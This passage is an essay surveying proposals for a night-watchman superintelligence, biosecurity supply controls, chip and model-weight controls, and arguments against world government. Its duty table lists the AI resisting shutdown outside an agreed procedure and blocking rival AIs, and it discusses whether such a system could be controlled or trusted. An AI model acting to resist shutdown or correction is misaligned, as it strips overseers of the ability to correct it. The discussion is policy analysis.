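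The same difficulty affects a suggestion by a reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* to have several watchmen with separate territories instead. People could move to the territory whose watchman they liked, and the reader welcomed the fact that some watchmen would be lax, because this would make a global tyranny less likely. The arrangement may suit many purposes, but a pathogen from the laxest territory would spread to all the others.

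*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues more generally that the more urgent a global problem is, the fewer other duties the responsible body should have. Its main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and helps countries develop nuclear power. The author attributes the agency's success to this narrow mandate, and thinks its credibility would collapse if activists used it to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran. The example suggests that governments cooperate more readily with a body that leaves their other affairs alone. It is weaker evidence about a body with the power to use force, because more powerful countries can ignore the agency, as the author concedes.

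His other example, the United States federal government, is a warning. The country's founders meant it mainly for common defence and economic integration, and the Tenth Amendment limited it to the powers listed in the constitution, but it now runs programmes in health, education and welfare. The author blames this expansion on Franklin Roosevelt, who he believes used the urgency of the Great Depression as a pretext. Many Americans are glad of those programmes, but the example still shows that a written limit may not hold and that an emergency can help to remove it.

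Outsiders have reasons to widen the remit too. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) argues that when one group is dominant and successful, people gain more by shifting it slightly towards their own views than by building a rival. A global enforcement body would be more dominant than any institution in history, so campaigners of every kind would want it to take up their cause.

### Why the list of duties grows

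*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* includes a list that begins with mass killing and ends with the manners of diplomats, and it grew that broad without any campaigner pushing to enlarge it.

| Duty | Example | Connection with mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Stop an invasion, a genocide or the release of a virus | Direct |
| Stop rival ASIs | Block or inspect training runs | Protects the watchman's ability to act |
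| Protect itself | Resist any shutdown outside the agreed procedure | Protects the watchman's ability to act |
| Stop premature claims to space | Halt probes that a country sends to colonize its claim | Mostly concerns who owns what later |
| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | Oppose permanent, AI-enforced authoritarianism | Mostly concerns how people live later |
| Stop underhanded bargaining | Prevent one country from extorting a deal from another | Little or none |

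The bottom row clearly does not belong on the short list of an emergency-only power, and the two above it are doubtful. The author included them because he wants to prevent catastrophes without giving up much of the value of the long-term future, and the second aim makes lock-in and space relevant. He imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other powers all of Canada and receives the whole Milky Way except the Earth. The signatories could not have known what they were trading, and had no right to speak for people not yet born.

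One reader replied that people today would ignore such a treaty. Most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between themselves. That is a fair answer to a claim that exists only on paper, but it is less reassuring when a country has already sent out probes and can defend what they have taken.

Another reader's comment helps explain why bargaining is on the list. Today, countries that cannot agree may go to war as a last resort, and what each expects from a war affects what it will accept in negotiations. If the watchman forbids war, something else has to determine what happens when negotiations fail. On Earth, everyone could keep what they have. That rule would not cover unclaimed resources in space, so the designers would have to invent one that does, and any major power that expected to lose by it might oppose the whole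 plan. The author hopes to leave such questions to wiser people in the future, but a ban on war would require settling some of them early.

His example of underhanded bargaining is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. A critic replied that most bargaining involves some kind of leverage, so it is unclear what the rule would forbid. The critic also thought the additional duties would ruin the plan, because no major nation would willingly give up invasion as a last resort, and because the watchman should not settle international conflicts if the danger is human extinction.

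The duty to stop rivals is harder to remove, because a rival that could overpower the watchman could also protect people planning a forbidden attack. But a ban on rivals makes a system illegal because it is strong, even if nobody intends any harm with it. A purely defensive AI might break the ban because it could resist the watchman. As technology improves, more systems will reach that level unless the watchman improves faster.

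Forethought's version starts with a narrow code, but its powers could also grow. The watchman could enforce contracts between distant star systems if the parties asked it to, and Forethought says it could "maybe" collect taxes for public goods. A vote of everyone could also add new prohibitions.

Even a short rule can require a great deal of interpretation. To enforce Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering, the watchman would need to know what suffering is and which beings can suffer. Such watchmen also appear briefly in a supplement on space to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, although Forethought notes that the idea is older. The supplement has a similar problem defining slavery and torture. A reader of *AI 2040* welcomed its admission that advanced AI might have to think hard about where the boundaries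 lie.

Peacekeeping on Earth also raises hard cases, because the watchman cannot always leave everyone alone. A reader of the 2025 essay asked what it should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a state that was massacring it. The watchman would have to decide whether Taiwan is part of China before it could treat the police operation as an invasion. If it treated the secession as an internal matter, it would be standing by during a genocide.

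Another reader, who had independently thought of a "Guardian AI", offered the best candidate for a genuinely short list. The Guardian AI would intervene only to prevent other powerful self-improving AI systems and self-replicating weapons, including engineered pathogens. The reader warned that the idea becomes much more difficult once it expands to general peacekeeping. A Guardian AI would allow ordinary wars to continue, which many supporters of a night-watchman would find hard to accept. But it would not need a theory of fair bargaining or a position on Taiwan.

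### Monitoring between emergencies

Even a Guardian AI that intervened only once in a century might have to monitor all the time, because it would not know when someone was going to attempt a catastrophic misuse of technology.

A short list of prohibitions could still require extensive monitoring, because the amount needed depends on how easily the forbidden acts can be done in secret, which the people who write the list cannot control. If only a few thousand specialists could make a dangerous virus, monitoring their laboratories and suppliers might be enough, but if anyone could make one at home, enforcing the same prohibition would require monitoring homes.

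The watchman would also need surveillance to protect itself. A critic of the 2025 proposal pointed out that the watchman would need enough of it to prevent surprise attacks and attempts to overthrow it. This monitoring would look for the watchman's opponents, who may include people who object only to its power and don't want to hurt anyone else. The essay proposes "minimally intrusive surveillance", but even the minimum could be extensive if the watchman has to detect every serious plan to switch it off.

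Forethought accepts that surveillance would probably have to be fairly extensive, and thinks it plausible that the watchman would monitor every large industrial facility in a star system. It hopes that monitoring individuals, as Bostrom's freedom tags would, won't be necessary. It would also make the checks stricter for greater dangers. A few people could avoid their galactic taxes without disaster, but the checks against vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect.

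One reader of the 2025 essay argued that a narrow remit could justify more monitoring. Ordinary police enforce a wide range of laws, so giving them unlimited powers of search would expose people to trouble over minor matters. Inspectors who could report only self-replicating weapons might search more widely and do less harm. The reader thought AI inspectors could make this possible, because their memories can be wiped. Another reader replied that people would by default distrust a promise to ignore everything else, and that once such searches were normal, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. On this view, a narrow remit limits the harm only if there are also limits on what anyone can do with the information.

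### What an AI enforcer would add

A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* found its proposal similar in spirit to American attempts to police the world while promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, and asked what an AI would do better. An AI might make more credible commitments, judge disputes more impartially, or enforce the rules without exploiting its power.

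The reader was sceptical about commitments because countries can already make very strong ones, such as agreeing to attack anyone who breaks a particular rule. The reader thought they do not do so because they do not know what they want to commit to. Impartial judges are not new either, and powerful states have rarely deferred to them. The most promising difference was in carrying out the rules, since an AI might use its surveillance only for the permitted purpose, but the reader suspected that human institutions could have managed something similar and had failed to for other reasons.

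Forethought's support depends on a guarantee close to this, and several readers doubted that anyone could provide it. One mentioned emergent misalignment, the finding that training a language model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, a well-behaved watchman would probably have values that go beyond keeping the peace, and governments would be right to doubt its neutrality. This reader favoured the version in which separate systems decide, check and act. Another wondered whether anything truly intelligent might be impossible to control in the long run.

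Others asked why anyone who could build a trustworthy superintelligence would give it such a modest job instead of asking it to help people flourish. The proposal's answer is that people should make the larger decisions later, when they are safer and have much better advice. They might form a world government, and the watchman would not interfere as long as nobody was forced to join.

One critic still could not believe in a machine that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill", and considered the plan a form of mass disempowerment and lock-in. The author addresses the lock-in worry in the essay, arguing that the watchman has a limited role and would not decide how to divide up the universe. But the watchman would decide which countries and AI systems would be allowed to become strong enough to challenge it, and that would affect who has a say when the larger decisions are made.

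## The case for defences and controlled supplies instead, and how well they work

Someone who wants to start a pandemic usually has to buy DNA from a company, and someone who wants help from a powerful AI system needs a model that a company trained on expensive chips. People who prefer defences and controlled supplies think that governments can block most dangerous projects at a few chokepoints like these, and that respirators, clean air and vaccines can limit the harm from the rest. If they are right, nobody needs a general power to intervene anywhere in the world, because a supplier can refuse an order without monitoring anything else the customer does, and a respirator works even if no police force foresaw the attack.

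### Friendly worlds and protective technologies

Nielsen calls the optimistic assumption behind this position the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if humanity stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, and Nielsen thinks of the two as ends of a range. Both could be true, however, because Nielsen's is about the end of civilization, while Bostrom's requires only devastation. If small groups could repeatedly kill a billion people but could never end civilization, the world would be friendly in Nielsen's sense and vulnerable in Bostrom's. Anyone who relies on defences therefore has to go beyond Nielsen's hypothesis and claim that defences can also prevent such devastation.

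For most of his life, Nielsen assumed that the world was friendly. He thought that societies should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. He now doubts that this can continue forever, and complains that many technologists assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

His point about immunity, which favours defences, applies to other dangers. Fire is easier to live with in a city that has fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. The order of inventions also matters. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would make a large difference if it came before many countries had long-range missiles. But he allows for "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any order. He finds one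 example, a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, implausible, but he worries more about an easily made self-replicating machine.

If the order in which technologies arrive matters, people can try to influence it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It doesn't require anyone to give up an invention forever. He advises scientists not to work on biological weapons or on separating isotopes with lasers, and to think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines. He would prefer them to work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. In July 2026 the United States adopted a policy to slow dangerous research. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy restricts "dangerous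 gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and judges research by its possible consequences instead of by a short list of regulated microbes.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), which he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, and to prefer those that don't give a central authority more control. This preference separates him from Bostrom, who counts tools for finding secret weapons programmes as protective even though a government would operate them. Buterin has since also discussed a temporary pause on large-scale computing hardware.

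Nielsen argues that markets undersupply safety because companies can't charge everyone they protect. A company that makes a building's air safer also protects people who never enter it, because visitors are less likely to infect them later, but it can charge only the building's owner. He argues that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to fix this. He suggests new financial instruments, or a tax on technologies that endanger other people, perhaps including an "AI danger tax".

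### Whether wide access helps defenders

Buterin's distrust of central control has a close parallel in the debate about AI models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, responds to proposals that governments should license the development of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never help to cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to deny the public direct access to the model and let people use it only through a restricted service.

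Howard thinks this would fail as a safety measure and concentrate power. The companies with full access could use their models to build better ones, pulling further ahead of everyone else. Criminals and governments would try to steal the models, which are files that anyone can copy, and ambitious people would try to get jobs where they could use them. He would rather let everyone have the full technology. He thinks most people would use it to create and protect, and independent experts in computer security and biological weapons could look for threats with the same tools as attackers.

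He does favour regulating dangerous uses of AI, holding people liable for harm, and securing sensitive equipment and laboratories. He says that if a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all those printers would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than controlling the world's computers. He therefore agrees with supporters of chokepoints on biology, but disagrees with them about whether an AI model should be a chokepoint too.

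Howard's argument works well for software that people update often, because one defender can find and fix a flaw and millions of users can install the fix that night. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object that many of the most dangerous targets can't be protected so quickly. A virus may spread much faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. The software that runs power grids and water systems can go without security fixes for years, because operators can't interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore share technologies widely if they favour defence, and restrict them if they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Howard's observation that most people are good is less reassuring for viruses, because a single release may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

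### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Whether a technology favours attack or defence can change as people put more effort into it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both models, when attacker and defender both invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

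A simplified cyberattack case shows why. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only flaws that it alone finds. The chance that a given flaw is usable is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]²⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw |
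|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 2 per cent |

When attackers and defenders search little for software flaws, most flaws stay unknown to both. As both search more, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find nearly all of them. If AI made everyone much better at searching code, software might become less secure for some years and then much more secure.

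The result depends on the flaws being limited in number and quick for the defender to fix. Biology is harder because nobody can immunise eight billion people overnight, and an attacker can look for a new pathogen after doctors have learned to treat the last one. Some physical defences come closer to the favourable end of the table. For example, an air filter that removes nearly all small particles also removes viruses that nobody has yet identified. But even if enough investment eventually favours defence in every field, the world must first pass through the stages in the table's middle rows, and a vulnerable world might be devastated during them.

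### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from companies. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from chemically made DNA of this kind. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first safeguards to private groups, which developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily.

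A DNA supplier's software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers have agreed on a common procedure through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who represents a company that screens, calls for the government to require all suppliers to do so. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a competitor that skips it may win business.

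The consortium has said that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Capacity is a poor measure of protection because an attacker needs only one careless supplier, which could be small. The number of companies matters too, and about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

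*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the conditions that Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, has proposed for calling the problem largely solved by 2030. More than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate researchers should still get their DNA cheaply and easily, and a would-be attacker shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers are lax. These are goals, so the industry has probably not met them yet.

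On 5 November 2026 the White House tightened American rules with a policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Certified suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorized. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect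 in October 2027.

The federal policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that a supplier serving only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can also change the policy. Bills in Congress would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make screening compulsory for every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A California bill, AB 1864, has similar aims within the state.

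The idea has unusually wide support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They worry that AI could remove much of the need for expertise, which has so far kept most people who might want biological weapons from getting them. If that happens, controlling the physical materials will matter more.

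In published tests of screening, some suppliers have filled orders that they should have refused, and screening software has missed some dangerous sequences. But after a study that Wittmann and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, screening providers updated their software and caught on average about 97 per cent of the test sequences that the researchers considered most likely to be harmful. Under the new American policy, NIST will run its own tests, so buyers and regulators will no longer have to rely only on suppliers' assurances.

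Even Esvelt, who has long pressed for stronger controls, welcomed the policy as a start that will make misuse harder. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays all three reactions from an article in *Science*.

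### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

A government can provide vaccines, hospitals and clean air without any other government's consent, which is not true of any supply control. Bostrom's delinquent state puts its neighbours at risk by failing to police its own people, but those neighbours can still buy respirators.

The first task is to notice the outbreak. Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with unusual symptoms, which takes a long time if the infection is slow to make people ill. HIV spread for decades before American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. This method doesn't require knowing beforehand which pathogen to look for.

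Detecting an outbreak earlier can give a government valuable time. If the number of people infected doubles every three days, a system that detects the outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the virus gives about 20 days more warning than one that detects it at one in 100. That would be enough time to hand out equipment the government had already stored, though it would not have been enough to keep Omicron inside one country.

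They would not be enough to make a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine against it that December. Governments and vaccine makers have since adopted a goal of 100 days for the next pandemic. At one doubling every three days, 100 days allows 33 doublings, which would turn one case into more than eight billion. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, but something else still has to hold back a fast virus until the vaccine arrives.

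Esvelt proposes protective equipment for the people who keep food, water, electricity and policing going. If they stay home out of fear, many more people could die than the virus alone would kill. Good respirators already exist. An American N95 mask must filter out at least 95 per cent of the particles in a standard test, and reusable rubber respirators last much longer and usually seal better. The difficulties are practical ones, such as storing enough respirators, fitting them properly and persuading people to keep them on for a whole shift. Workers also have to go home, where their families may be infected.

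Cleaner air protects people without their having to do anything. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues tested lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin. The lamps reduced the live bacteria in the air by about 98 per cent within minutes. The test covered one room and one bacterium, so it doesn't show how many infections the lamps would prevent in a town. Conventional ultraviolet lamps have had mixed results in schools. William Wells installed them in some Philadelphia schools, and during a measles epidemic in 1941 far fewer susceptible pupils there caught the disease. Later trials elsewhere found much less benefit, perhaps because the children also infected one another on buses and at home.

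Several imperfect defences can together stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect three others, the epidemic shrinks once defences prevent more than two thirds of those infections. Respirators that prevented half of them and clean air that prevented half of the remainder would reduce the number each person infects from 3 to 0.75. If each person would normally infect ten others, the same two measures would reduce that number only to 2.5, and the virus would keep spreading. An attacker who could choose the most contagious virus could therefore overcome defences that work well against ordinary diseases.

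### Chips, models and customers

For AI, the most detailed plan for controlling supplies is the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced AI chips to enriched uranium because few companies can make either, both are physical objects that inspectors can count, and the amount someone has largely determines what they can do with it. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

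Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and the owner would have to report any resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would verify the disposal of old ones. A chip can also estimate its position by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, accurately enough to show which country it is in. It could stop working if someone smuggled it abroad or if its authorization ran out. They expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

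Howard doubted in 2023 that controls on computing power could work at all. He wrote that the chips that train AI models also run computer games, and that thousands of people could connect their machines over the internet to train a model together. A complete control system would therefore have to monitor personal computers. This is a serious objection to any plan to stop all training, but a much weaker one to a plan that only tries to keep very large collections of specialized chips away from terrorists.

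Counting chips does not stop someone from copying a finished model, so the second part of the plan protects the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep the weights from terrorists and to stop insiders from leaking them for ideological reasons. They do not think AI companies can realistically keep the weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and they warn that trying could drive away many of the companies' foreign researchers. They would also like an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with expert-level knowledge of virology.

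This chokepoint is weakest when developers publish their models. If even one developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall them. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 model might help people make biological and other weapons, and kept the weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. CFG admits that those benchmarks don't measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, but there is no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish. CFG proposes one that would let developers release more capable models openly only after showing that they were safe enough.

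The third part concerns models that people use over the internet while the company keeps the weights. The company can train the model to decline harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. Virologists could still get help with legitimate research after proving their identity, and the company could cut off anyone who kept trying to get round the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of such attempts before one succeeded. They propose making developers partly liable by default if someone uses their model to cause great harm, which would give developers a reason to keep improving the safeguards.

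These controls are meant for terrorists and small hostile states. For the great powers, the same strategy relies on the threat of sabotage. Each would disable a rival's AI project if it looked like a bid for world domination, by hacking if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. The plan therefore involves no global enforcement body, but it still relies on intervention. Rival governments would decide when to intervene, with no court or treaty to determine when they may.

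### National laws in place of a world body

Supply controls work best if every country has them, and the UN Security Council has tried to achieve this for weapons of mass destruction. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all member states to refuse to help terrorists and other non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activities, and keep effective control over related materials, including at their borders. Each state enforces its own laws, without a world police force. A committee of the Council collects reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it.

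More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent the committee at least one report. But a report can describe a law that nobody enforces, and the committee can't inspect or punish countries. The Council has repeatedly called full implementation a "long-term task" and has extended the committee's mandate until 2032. The resolution also lets states decide what counts as effective control, so a government can say it complies without requiring DNA companies to screen anything.

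Outside help can fill some of these gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The two countries had recently been enemies, but neither wanted terrorists to get these materials.

Trade can also spread screening rules to other countries. If American law required every company that sells DNA to American customers to screen orders, foreign companies would have to screen or lose a very large market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that this could lead to screening in much of the world without a treaty, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. The November policy covers only buyers with federal money, so it is a modest start.

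A supplier with no American customers would face none of this pressure. Such a supplier is a more serious gap than a country with a weak police force, because it can serve plotters anywhere if its checks are lax. Customs officers may not catch the package. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents have no standard way to identify suspect biological material, and that past interceptions have owed much to luck. ChinaTalk therefore wants the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. Requiring screening would be a small concession for either government, since it mostly affects DNA companies and hardly slows AI development. If both countries required it, their rules would cover many of the suppliers that American rules alone can't reach.

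### What partial protection is worth

Bostrom replies that such measures cover only some of the possible threats, and perhaps only for a time. Supplies that are hard to get today may become easy to get. People with benchtop machines can already make DNA without ordering it from a company, which is why the new American policy has to regulate the machines as well. A discovery like the easily made nuclear weapon he imagines would bypass every chokepoint.

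Partial protection can still achieve a great deal if few enough people have access. On the illustrative figures used earlier, supply controls that cut the number of people with access from a million to 30,000 would make attacks more than thirty times rarer, without the police having to watch anyone.

Layers of protection help in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes in one slice lie over solid parts of the next. Three independent measures that each stop 80 per cent of attempts would together let through 0.8 per cent. If a million people had access, there would be about one attack every 1,250 years instead of one every ten. Real measures are less independent, because a specialist who can get past one will probably be better than most people at getting past the others.

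But if all eight billion people had access, the same three measures would still let through about six attacks a year. Partial protection is enough only if mass destruction never becomes truly easy, or becomes so only after defences are good enough for us to survive it. Supporters of partial protection can fairly answer that a global enforcement body would also struggle then, since it would have to intercept about 99.999 per cent of attempts. Nielsen thinks the only protection against a recipe that no defence can stop would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it, which is far beyond what DNA suppliers and chip inspectors could do.

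## The case that a global power would be the greater danger

Opponents of a global enforcement body first point to how many people governments have killed. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that brutal governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. Terrorists would have to repeat it nearly every day for a century to kill as many people as those governments did. Max Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, goes further and calls the state the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

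The historical record can't settle the matter, because those governments had the means of mass killing and small groups did not. Bostrom worries that small groups may one day have them too. Even the worst governments killed well under 15 per cent of the world's population, which is his threshold, but none of them ruled the whole world.

### Why past tyrannies ended

In chapter extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether regimes like Hitler's, Stalin's and Mao's are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

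Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the last. The safest way to raise believers is to keep them away from foreign ideas, but a country that does this falls dangerously behind its rivals. If it lets future leaders learn from the outside world, they may see that freer people live better and lose faith in the regime. A world regime would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders with little risk. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger. The main technological danger, in his view, is anything that helps with succession, such as drugs that let a dictator live much longer or tests that identify loyal successors.

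In his chapter, Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one, and admits that these figures are guesswork. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he warns that unifying the world against some threat may be more dangerous than the threat, but adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* accepts that the world may need global monitoring and enforcement, and that totalitarians could capture them. It says permanent totalitarianism is not particularly likely, partly because the rest of the world would resist. A regime that already ruled everyone would not face that resistance.

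Caplan's account of totalitarianism also gives supporters of an emergency-only power their best reply. He says that the regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. A body that only stops engineered plagues does not aim to change people in this way, but the danger is that people with that aim might take it over.

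### No exit and no rival

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and considers nationalism one of the great evils of the modern world. He opposes world government for similar reasons. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that moving to another country is often a better way to choose a government than voting. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most people sensibly spend little time studying politics. Someone deciding where to live will get what they choose, so they have good reason to learn about their options. Under a world government, people could choose only by voting, in an electorate of billions, and most voters would know very little about conditions on other continents.

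Somin, like Bostrom, worries that a world government would leave no foreign examples to encourage reform. The prosperity of the West helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and the new democracies in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged those in Latin America. A world government would also have no foreign retaliation to fear. If it had the only nuclear weapons and became a tyranny, it could destroy a rebellious city as a warning to other cities.

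To illustrate how a small risk builds up, he supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and says that this gives a 37 per cent chance over a century. The correct figure is 63 per cent, and 37 per cent is the chance that it would still be a democracy. The correction strengthens his point, although the 1 per cent is only an example. He estimates that if there were a world government, the chance of full totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than half.

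Much of this applies only weakly to an emergency-only power. People could still move between countries, and governments would still compete over taxes, schools and most other things, but nobody could move out of reach of the body's inspectors. Somin also thinks that strong global institutions may gradually become an undeclared world state, which could be more dangerous than a declared one because fewer people would notice in time to oppose it.

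His alternative is cooperation among the major powers. He points out that a handful of them produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them could achieve most of the needed cuts even if every other country ignored it. This argument is much less convincing for engineered pathogens, since a single lax country could endanger all the others.

### Whether a single body would prevent the catastrophe

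Other critics doubt that a global power would give the world much protection in return for these risks. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), Craig Lerner, also a law professor at George Mason, compares supporters of global governance to the survivors of the Flood in Genesis who start building a tower to heaven. He reads the tower partly as an attempt to be safe from another disaster. God gives the builders different languages and scatters them, and Lerner suggests that this division did them good.

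Lerner denies that global threats automatically require global governance, because countries do not face the same dangers. The people of Yakutsk in Siberia, where the average January temperature is −38°C, may not mind some warming. Germany covers so little of the Earth that a random asteroid has only a 0.07 per cent chance of hitting it directly. But an engineered virus could reach every country, and governments can do something about it, so Lerner's examples have little bearing on the case that worries Bostrom most.

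His argument for redundancy is more relevant. Separate countries try different approaches, so one may avoid a mistake that another makes. A single body that wrongly judged a kind of experiment to be safe would make that mistake everywhere. A chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, adds that strict central control could leave everyone else with no experience of handling hostile uses of a technology, which would make things worse if the control ever failed. Redundancy works better for developing vaccines than for policing. A country can use a vaccine that another has invented, but countries mostly police separate territories, so if the French police miss a laboratory in Lyon, the Japanese police won't be watching it either.

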